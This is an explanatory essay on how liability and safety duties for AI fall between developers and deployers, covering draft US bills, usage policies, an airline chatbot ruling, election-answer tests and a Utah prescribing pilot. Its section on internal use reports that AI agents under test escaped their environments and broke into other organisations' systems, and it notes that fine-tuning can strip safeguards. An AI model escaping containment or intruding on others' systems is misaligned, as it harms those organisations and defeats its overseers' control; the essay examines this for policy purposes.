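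The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act would treat an accountant's mistake differently. Suppose her AI tool invents a tax deduction, she files the return without checking it, and her client has to pay a penalty. Under the RISE Act, the client could sue only the accountant, provided the developer had published what the bill requires. Under the AI LEAD Act, the client could also sue the developer, but would have to show that the tool was defective or came without adequate warnings.

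Lummis's approach has considerable merit when the user is a professional. An accountant has training, a licence she could lose and probably insurance, and she can look the deduction up. She also gets information from the developer that Rite Aid never got from its vendors. Without this approach, a developer that fears lawsuits over every weakness it discloses might disclose as little as possible.

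But once a developer has published a flaw, the bill gives the developer no legal reason to repair it. In the earlier example of a vendor with 100 shops, the vendor didn't make a worthwhile repair because only the shops had to pay. The same could happen with a developer and thousands of accountants. A busy professional who knows about a flaw may also miss some instances of it. The passport officers White and colleagues tested often made mistakes despite daily practice.

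A compromise would protect a developer only for weaknesses that it has disclosed and could not have repaired at reasonable cost. This would require expert evidence, so it would be more expensive to apply than either bill's rule.

Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse with this Congress unless it passes them in the next few weeks. The RISE Act would not have helped the vendors in the facial recognition cases, because shop guards are not professionals serving clients. The AI LEAD Act could have applied to those vendors.

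### What developers already require by contract

The laws barely cover businesses that use general-purpose models, so most of the rules for those businesses come from the developers' terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require some human supervision of important decisions, though in different words.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect in September 2025, has special requirements for high-risk uses in fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing. A qualified professional must review the advice or decision before it becomes final. If people see the model's output directly, the business must tell them that it uses AI, no later than the start of each session. These requirements apply only to consumer-facing uses, so they may not cover a tool that one company sells to another for the buyer's staff.

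OpenAI's *Usage Policies* of October 2025 forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, credit, housing, insurance, migration and law enforcement. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 forbids automated decisions without human supervision in high-risk fields if the decisions materially harm people's rights.

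Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms make customers responsible for deciding whether the output suits their purpose and whether a human should review it. Anthropic's terms also require customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

Under the policies, a landlord who uses a language model to turn down tenants must have a person review each case and, for some models, tell applicants about the AI. But the policies don't specify how long the reviewer must spend, what training she needs or whether she must form her own view first. Under the contracts alone, a clerk's approval of 300 rejections an hour might count as human review. Colorado's new law is better on this point because it requires a trained reviewer who looks at the primary evidence and has the authority to overrule the software.

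These terms can also matter in court. A retailer that ignored a developer's written instruction to supervise the model would be in much the same position as Rite Aid was with its vendor's disclaimer. If a developer forbids using its model for unsupervised hiring decisions and an employer in Colorado does so anyway, the state's new law gives the developer a good defence, provided its salespeople haven't promoted the model for that use.

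Developers keep some of the monitoring themselves. They run automated checks for misuse and can suspend customers that break the rules. By default, OpenAI has kept business customers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for this purpose and Google for 55, although some large customers can arrange for the developer to keep nothing. The checks are good at finding someone who repeatedly asks how to write a computer virus, but they are much less useful for catching ordinary mistakes, because the text of a rejection letter does not show whether the applicant deserved the flat. Facewatch's analysts have the same difficulty detecting when shop staff wrongly approach a customer.

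A person harmed by a breach of these policies usually can't enforce them. Only the developer can, and it loses a paying customer if it does. Facewatch did suspend the user who had wrongly listed Byron Long, but only after Long had obtained the shop's video himself.

The contracts divide financial losses less evenly than safety work. All three companies promise to defend many of their business customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright. This is sensible because the developer chose the training material and the customer could not inspect it. The companies make no such general promise about claims of discrimination or bad advice, though these problems can also come from training. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms limit what the developer owes to roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A small firm that spends $200 a month could therefore recover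 about $2,400, however large the claim against it. Big customers can negotiate better terms.

### When the developer is its own deployer

Contracts cannot assign safety duties when a developer uses its own model, because there is no other party. AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and test other models, often before the public can buy them. This internal use involves no customer who could ask for test results or report a fault.

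In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 2 August that year, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce its rules. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict or withdraw the model from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

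The two companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first such requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

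Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers have argued that this exemption covers both cases, since the agents escaped during tests. The exemption has a sound purpose. A company can hardly show that a model is safe before testing it, and no researcher would want to file paperwork with the EU before every experiment.

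The Commission has several possible answers. A weaker one is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into real organisations. The act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, which fits an accidental escape badly. A better argument is that once a company sells a model, its duty to assess systemic risks covers the model's whole life, including development. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described the possible breach similarly, as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a company tested a model unsafely and then released it, the Commission could treat the escape as evidence that the assessment behind the release was poor, without claiming to regulate the test itself. If the model was already on sale when the company tested it, the exemption for testing before sale would not obviously apply.

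The hardest case for the Commission would be a model that a company never releases. The act's preamble says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect anyone's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a preamble only helps to interpret the articles, and most of these apply to models on the EU market. A company could therefore have fewer duties for its most dangerous model if it did not release it. The EU's new product liability rules have the same gap.

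California has partly closed the gap on internal use. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test a model before both internal and external deployment.

Employees are most likely to notice problems with a model that nobody outside the company can use. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Illinois adds to those protections and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

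## Can deployers of general-purpose models carry the duties that retailers and police carry?

Many businesses offer their customers general-purpose models or products built on them. A customer who gets a wrong answer will usually complain to the business, since she is unlikely to know who built the model. The best-known ruling on such a complaint concerns an airline's chatbot.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A page linked in the same reply gave the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid over C$1,600, applied for the discount within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An airline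 representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

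The ruling is a modest precedent. In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, considers it a milestone but also an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used, and it may have been a script in which someone had typed the wrong sentence. No supplier took part in the case, so Rivers did not have to decide whether the airline could recover its money from one. He also applied a standard of reasonable care, which leaves open whether a deployer with a record of sensible tests would have won.

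Air Canada could have carried every duty for this mistake itself, because it wrote the refund rule. But general-purpose models also make mistakes that a deployer is much less able to find or fix.

| Duty | Shop or police force with facial recognition | Business with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | One task and two kinds of error | Many tasks, each with its own error rate |
| Monitoring | Staff can often see how an alert turned out | Customers may leave with a wrong answer and never report it |
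| Handling mistakes | Correct or delete a watchlist entry | Add an instruction or block a topic; a fault in the model needs its developer |
| Training | Employees act on the match | Often the customer acts on the answer directly |

### What can a deployer test?

In one way, a chatbot is much easier to test on site than facial recognition. An Air Canada employee who knew the refund rules could have typed in some questions and read the replies, with no need for 401 volunteers. If a chatbot gets one answer in seven wrong, a tester who asks 20 questions will find at least one error about 95% of the time, since 1 − (6/7)^20 ≈ 0.95. The tester should word each question several ways, because a language model's answer can depend on the phrasing.

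*CivicChats* describes a more thorough routine used by the builders of a chatbot for voters. A second model grades whole conversations against checklists, and the builders track how the chatbot's behaviour changes over time. They treat the chatbot's effect on voters as a separate question, which they are studying with users.

The difficulty is that customers ask about whatever they like. If a share *w*₁ of the questions concerns one topic and the model gets a share *e*₁ of those wrong, and so on for the other topics, then

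overall error rate = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

Suppose a model gets 1% of questions about opening hours wrong and 20% of questions about refunds. If a tenth of a shop's questions concern refunds and the rest concern opening hours, the model gets 2.9% of them wrong. If 70% of an airline's questions concern refunds, the error rate is 14.3%. The developer therefore cannot give both businesses one useful error rate, and neither business knows its own mix of questions until customers start asking them.

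Tests of chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections found very different error rates. Researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put popular Google searches about the elections to seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, including about a third of Claude's, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In 5.9% of the logistics answers, the fault could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all the election questions, though, only 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an earlier Forum AI test of four chatbots found at least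 one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers.

The testers used different chatbots and different questions, so both sets of figures may be right. A newspaper that wanted a chatbot for its voting guide would find the voting-logistics figures most useful, but it would still have to test the chatbot on its own state's rules.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A chatbot that refuses to answer cannot state a false deadline, just as a facial recognition system with a very high threshold raises few false alerts, but the voter still needs the deadline. A deployer that counts only wrong answers could therefore improve its score by refusing more questions in Spanish.

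Testers can't check some answers against a correct one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude for help with strategic voting. Claude recommended the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. A tester can check the facts behind that advice, but whether the advice was good is a political question. A business that doesn't want its chatbot to answer such questions has to block them.

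### Do the developer's tests predict the deployer's results?

Developers test how their models handle elections, but a high score may not measure accuracy. Two tests in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), for example, did not check whether the models' answers were right. One test used 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Two Claude models responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. In the other test, the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms.

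Anthropic published these results in April, and people may have been using newer models by October, so the results don't contradict the finding that one in three Claude answers on voting was wrong or outdated. But a buyer who took 99.8% to mean that Claude gave reliable voting advice would have been badly misled, much like a shop that chose its facial recognition by a ranking for police investigations. Two years earlier, AI Democracy Projects (2024) had argued for expert-led tests of models in the settings where people would use them, and tried this on five models with questions about voting.

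A developer could make its tests more useful by publishing results for common kinds of use, along with the test questions. Deployers could then rerun the questions closest to their own business and see whether their version of the product did as well. Anthropic has published the method and data for its test of political even-handedness, so this is feasible for at least some topics.

### Who supplies the safeguards?

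Companies that build on a model usually access it through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the model and receive its output. The API doesn't include everything the developer has added to its own app.

Anthropic trains some safeguards into Claude, so they come with the model. Others are part of Anthropic's own website, where Claude receives a system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation) and people who ask about voting see a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI has arranged to use voting information from the nonprofit behind TurboVote. A newspaper that builds a voting guide on Anthropic's programming interface has to write its own instructions, make sure web search is on, and design its own banner.

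In 2024 France called a snap election after Anthropic had finished collecting the model's training data. Anthropic dealt with the gap by explaining the model's cutoff date in the system prompt and the election banner. A business with its own app would have had to notice the gap and fix it separately.

A banner can direct a voter to the correct deadline even when the chatbot's answer is false. Testers should therefore grade both the answer and what the user sees around it.

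In 2024 Meta dismissed a test of its Llama 2 model's answers to election questions, which had accessed the model through a developer interface. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told Proof News, for *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, that this made the results "meaningless", because Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and the public used a different product, Meta AI. Asked how companies that built on Llama 2 should handle elections, he pointed to Meta's Responsible Use Guide and other resources. Roberts had a point about Meta's own product, but the test was a reasonable warning about the products other companies built on Llama 2, which the public would also use.

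There are good reasons not to make the developer apply every safeguard to everyone. It cannot put a banner in another company's app, and it doesn't know whether a question about polling day comes from a voter or a novelist. A firm that uses a model to sort invoices would gain nothing from election warnings. But a deployer cannot replace a safeguard it does not know about.

The developer should therefore list every safeguard that its own app has and its interface lacks, and offer as many of them as possible as components that customers can switch on. The list could go in the documents that EU law already requires model developers to give downstream firms. A deployer that serves the public should have to use these components, build its own or record why it needs neither. If a voter misses an election because the newspaper lacked a safeguard that the developer never mentioned, the developer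 should share the blame.

### Monitoring answers that change

A shop manager may find out within minutes that a guard has stopped the wrong man, but someone who gets a false registration deadline from a chatbot may not find out until weeks later. She may also not connect the error with the chatbot. The deployer therefore cannot rely on complaints to measure its error rate and has to read a sample of conversations.

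The answers can also change even when the deployer has done nothing. Sarah Cen and colleagues collected answers from language models throughout the campaign for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. For example, Joe Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent" after Kamala Harris replaced him. The researchers cautioned that news events may not have caused the changes. A deployer would find it even harder to tell whether the news or an update had changed the answers.

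Models can also change for the better. States United's *AI and Elections* found that AI platforms' accuracy was improving, although ChatGPT and Google AI still gave voters incomplete and inconsistent answers. A deployer can track changes with little effort by asking the same list of questions every week and after each update it knows of. The developer has to announce updates, and should keep the old version running long enough for customers to test the new one.

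Outsiders can do some of this work. *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026) describes a dashboard that MIT researchers run to track popular chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time. Outsiders are unlikely to build a similar dashboard for a chatbot's answers about an airline's refund policy.

### A monitoring plan from Utah

Utah has a much stricter plan for Nolla Health, a company that prescribes acne medicine. In October 2026 the company began a one-year pilot in which its AI system assesses adults from facial images and structured clinical data and issues prescriptions. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctors review the system's work in three stages, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*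 describe differently.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah's AI policy office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent doctors approve every prescription |
| 2 | Doctors review prescriptions daily after issue, for 500 patients | Doctors review prescriptions weekly after issue |
| 3 | Doctors review a weekly sample | Doctors audit a monthly sample of at least 10% |

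In the state's version, the company can apply to leave the first stage only when the doctors agree with the system at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that must block a prescription or send the patient to a human. This is better than moving on after a fixed number of patients, such as 100, because even if none of them came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%.

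Using two measures also makes sense. It is tolerable if doctors sometimes disagree with the system over which of two creams is slightly better, but not if the system prescribes to a pregnant patient whom the rules exclude.

Agreement rates may overstate the quality of the system's recommendations. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, and Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions in another Utah pilot, claimed 99% agreement with doctors' treatment plans, according to Deseret News (2026). A doctor who sees the recommendation first may accept it too readily, as the volunteers in the face-matching experiment did with "same" labels. The state could check this by having doctors choose a treatment for some patients before they see the system's recommendation.

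Sampling can also miss rare errors. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and one is dangerous, a 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including it. The plan therefore needs other ways to find such errors. Patients can ask to speak to a doctor at any time, free of charge. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and the report pauses automatic prescribing and returns every case to human review. Essex Police had no comparable trigger for pausing its cameras when they began to fail.

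The Doctronic pilot shows why a monitoring plan should track each use separately. At first, the system could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so many refills of one common medicine could have led to lighter review of medicines it had hardly handled. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the state has to approve the change to lighter review.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained about how late it had learned of the Doctronic agreement and strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards but promised to involve the board more, and a working group of board members now reviews proposals. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology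 that the Nolla pilot may raise questions under federal medical device law, which Utah cannot waive.

It is too early to judge the results of Nolla's system, but other deployers could copy part of its design. The system can choose only from approved treatment pathways and must hand over any other case, so its errors can be counted. An airline could similarly limit its chatbot to refunds and baggage, have staff approve the first few hundred answers on each topic, and then check samples. If it changed the underlying model, it should start again with full review.

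Few deployers will have a state office to negotiate the plan and audit the figures. They will also be tempted to end the expensive early stage too soon, especially if they charge only a few dollars a month. Someone outside the sales department should decide when to lighten the reviews.

### Faults that thousands of deployers share

Even a careful deployer may have too few customers to notice a fault in the model itself. Suppose 5,000 businesses use the same model, each has 2,000 conversations a month, and a fault spoils one conversation in 10,000. Customers will encounter the fault about 1,000 times a month, but in a given month 82% of the businesses will have no cases and fewer than 2% will have more than one. A business with one case will probably treat it as a fluke, so somebody has to combine the reports, and the developer is the only company connected to all of the businesses.

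Part of the argument for leaving most duties with developers is that they can run tests that their customers cannot. Anthropic, for example, tested whether its models could run political influence campaigns by themselves. The latest models refused nearly every task with their training and safeguards in place, but two models completed more than half of the tasks without the safeguards. A business that rents a Claude model cannot remove those safeguards, so it cannot find out how the model would behave without them. It also cannot retrain the model if a test finds something dangerous.

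The opposing argument is that harm depends on the setting, which only the deployer knows. No test at Anthropic or OpenAI would have revealed that Air Canada refused refunds after travel. The same sentence about drug doses may be harmless in a novel and dangerous in a hospital app. A developer that tried to foresee all uses would miss most of them or restrict the model so much that honest customers suffered.

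Both arguments are sound, but for different faults. The deployer can find and correct mistakes about its own prices, rules or patients, while the developer is responsible for finding dangerous abilities in the model. The hardest faults come from combining the model with the deployer's work, as when instructions that are harmless with one model cause trouble with another. The deployer can usually detect these faults by testing its finished product, though it may need the developer to explain them. The deployer should at least be able to switch the product off while it waits for an explanation.

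Correcting a mistake is also less certain with a chatbot than with a watchlist. If Facewatch deletes a false entry, no shop will receive an alert about it. A deployer that adds the right refund rule to a chatbot's instructions makes the wrong answer less likely, perhaps much less, but has to ask the question many times to find out how much. It can give the customer a more certain remedy by honouring what the chatbot promised, as Air Canada could have done for C$650.88.

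### When no trained employee stands in between

Training guards protects shoppers because a guard can decide not to act on an alert. No trained person checks a chatbot's answer before a voter reads it. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults, about 20 million people, had used chatbots to get this information. No company can train them all to recognise a false deadline, and a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. The deployer therefore has to build safeguards into the product, for example by linking each deadline to the election office's page.

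Employees still need training, including some who never speak to customers. Anyone who writes a chatbot's instructions can change how it behaves, much as a police officer can change a matching system's results by adjusting its match threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a project in which further training and prompting made language models significantly more persuasive but less accurate. A marketing employee who tells a sales chatbot to be more convincing could therefore unintentionally make it less truthful. The developer should warn customers about such known effects, and the deployer should retest the chatbot after every change to its instructions.

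Agents can remove another safeguard, human review before action. A facial recognition alert has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent with access to a booking system may cancel a flight before anyone has read its reasoning. Reviewing its work afterwards is enough only if the business can undo the damage. Utah's office is similarly less willing to allow a pilot when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to reverse.

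A deployer can decide which of an agent's actions need approval based on whether they can be reversed. A $20 refund can go through and be checked in the next day's sample, while deleting a customer's account should wait for an employee's approval. The deployer should set these limits because it knows which actions are reversible, and it should give the agent only the passwords it needs. But it has to rely on the developer to make an agent that stays within the limits. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got out of the companies' own test environments, so it would be unreasonable to expect an airline to contain such an agent by itself.

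### Open-weight and fine-tuned models

The developer of an open-weight model, such as Llama 2, publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot see the conversations, suspend a customer or withdraw a faulty version from people who have already copied it. A company that rents out computers to run such models could take over some of the monitoring. Anthropic made a similar arrangement for its own models in 2024, working with Amazon and Google to detect election-related harms by people who used the models through those companies' clouds. If the deployer runs the model on its own machines, only the deployer can monitor how it is used.

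In return, deployers who download a model get one that doesn't change unless they change it, so their tests stay valid for longer, except on facts that go out of date. A hospital can also keep patients' records off another company's servers. But deployers don't get repairs automatically, and may go on using a version with a known fault, as British police did with Cognitec's software.

The developer of an open-weight model can do little after release, so it has to do more beforehand. It should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, which Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. A test like Anthropic's with the safeguards removed is therefore more important than one with them in place. If the model can do something seriously dangerous without its safeguards, the developer should not publish the weights, because a warning in the documentation will not stop people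 who want to misuse it.

Fine-tuning is easier to supervise when it happens on the developer's computers. The developer can rerun its safety tests on each customer's version and tell the customer which results got worse. Each customer would add to the developer's costs, but much of the work could be automated. When a firm fine-tunes a downloaded model, only that firm knows what it changed, so it has to repeat the tests itself, even if the change is far too small to make the firm a provider under EU law.

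A small business may then download the modified model from a stranger, with no contract and no test results. The business can check whether the model knows its refund policy, but it can't realistically check whether the stranger weakened a safeguard against, say, helping a customer harm herself. It should choose a version that someone competent has tested since it was last modified, or buy a finished service from a company that will take responsibility for it.
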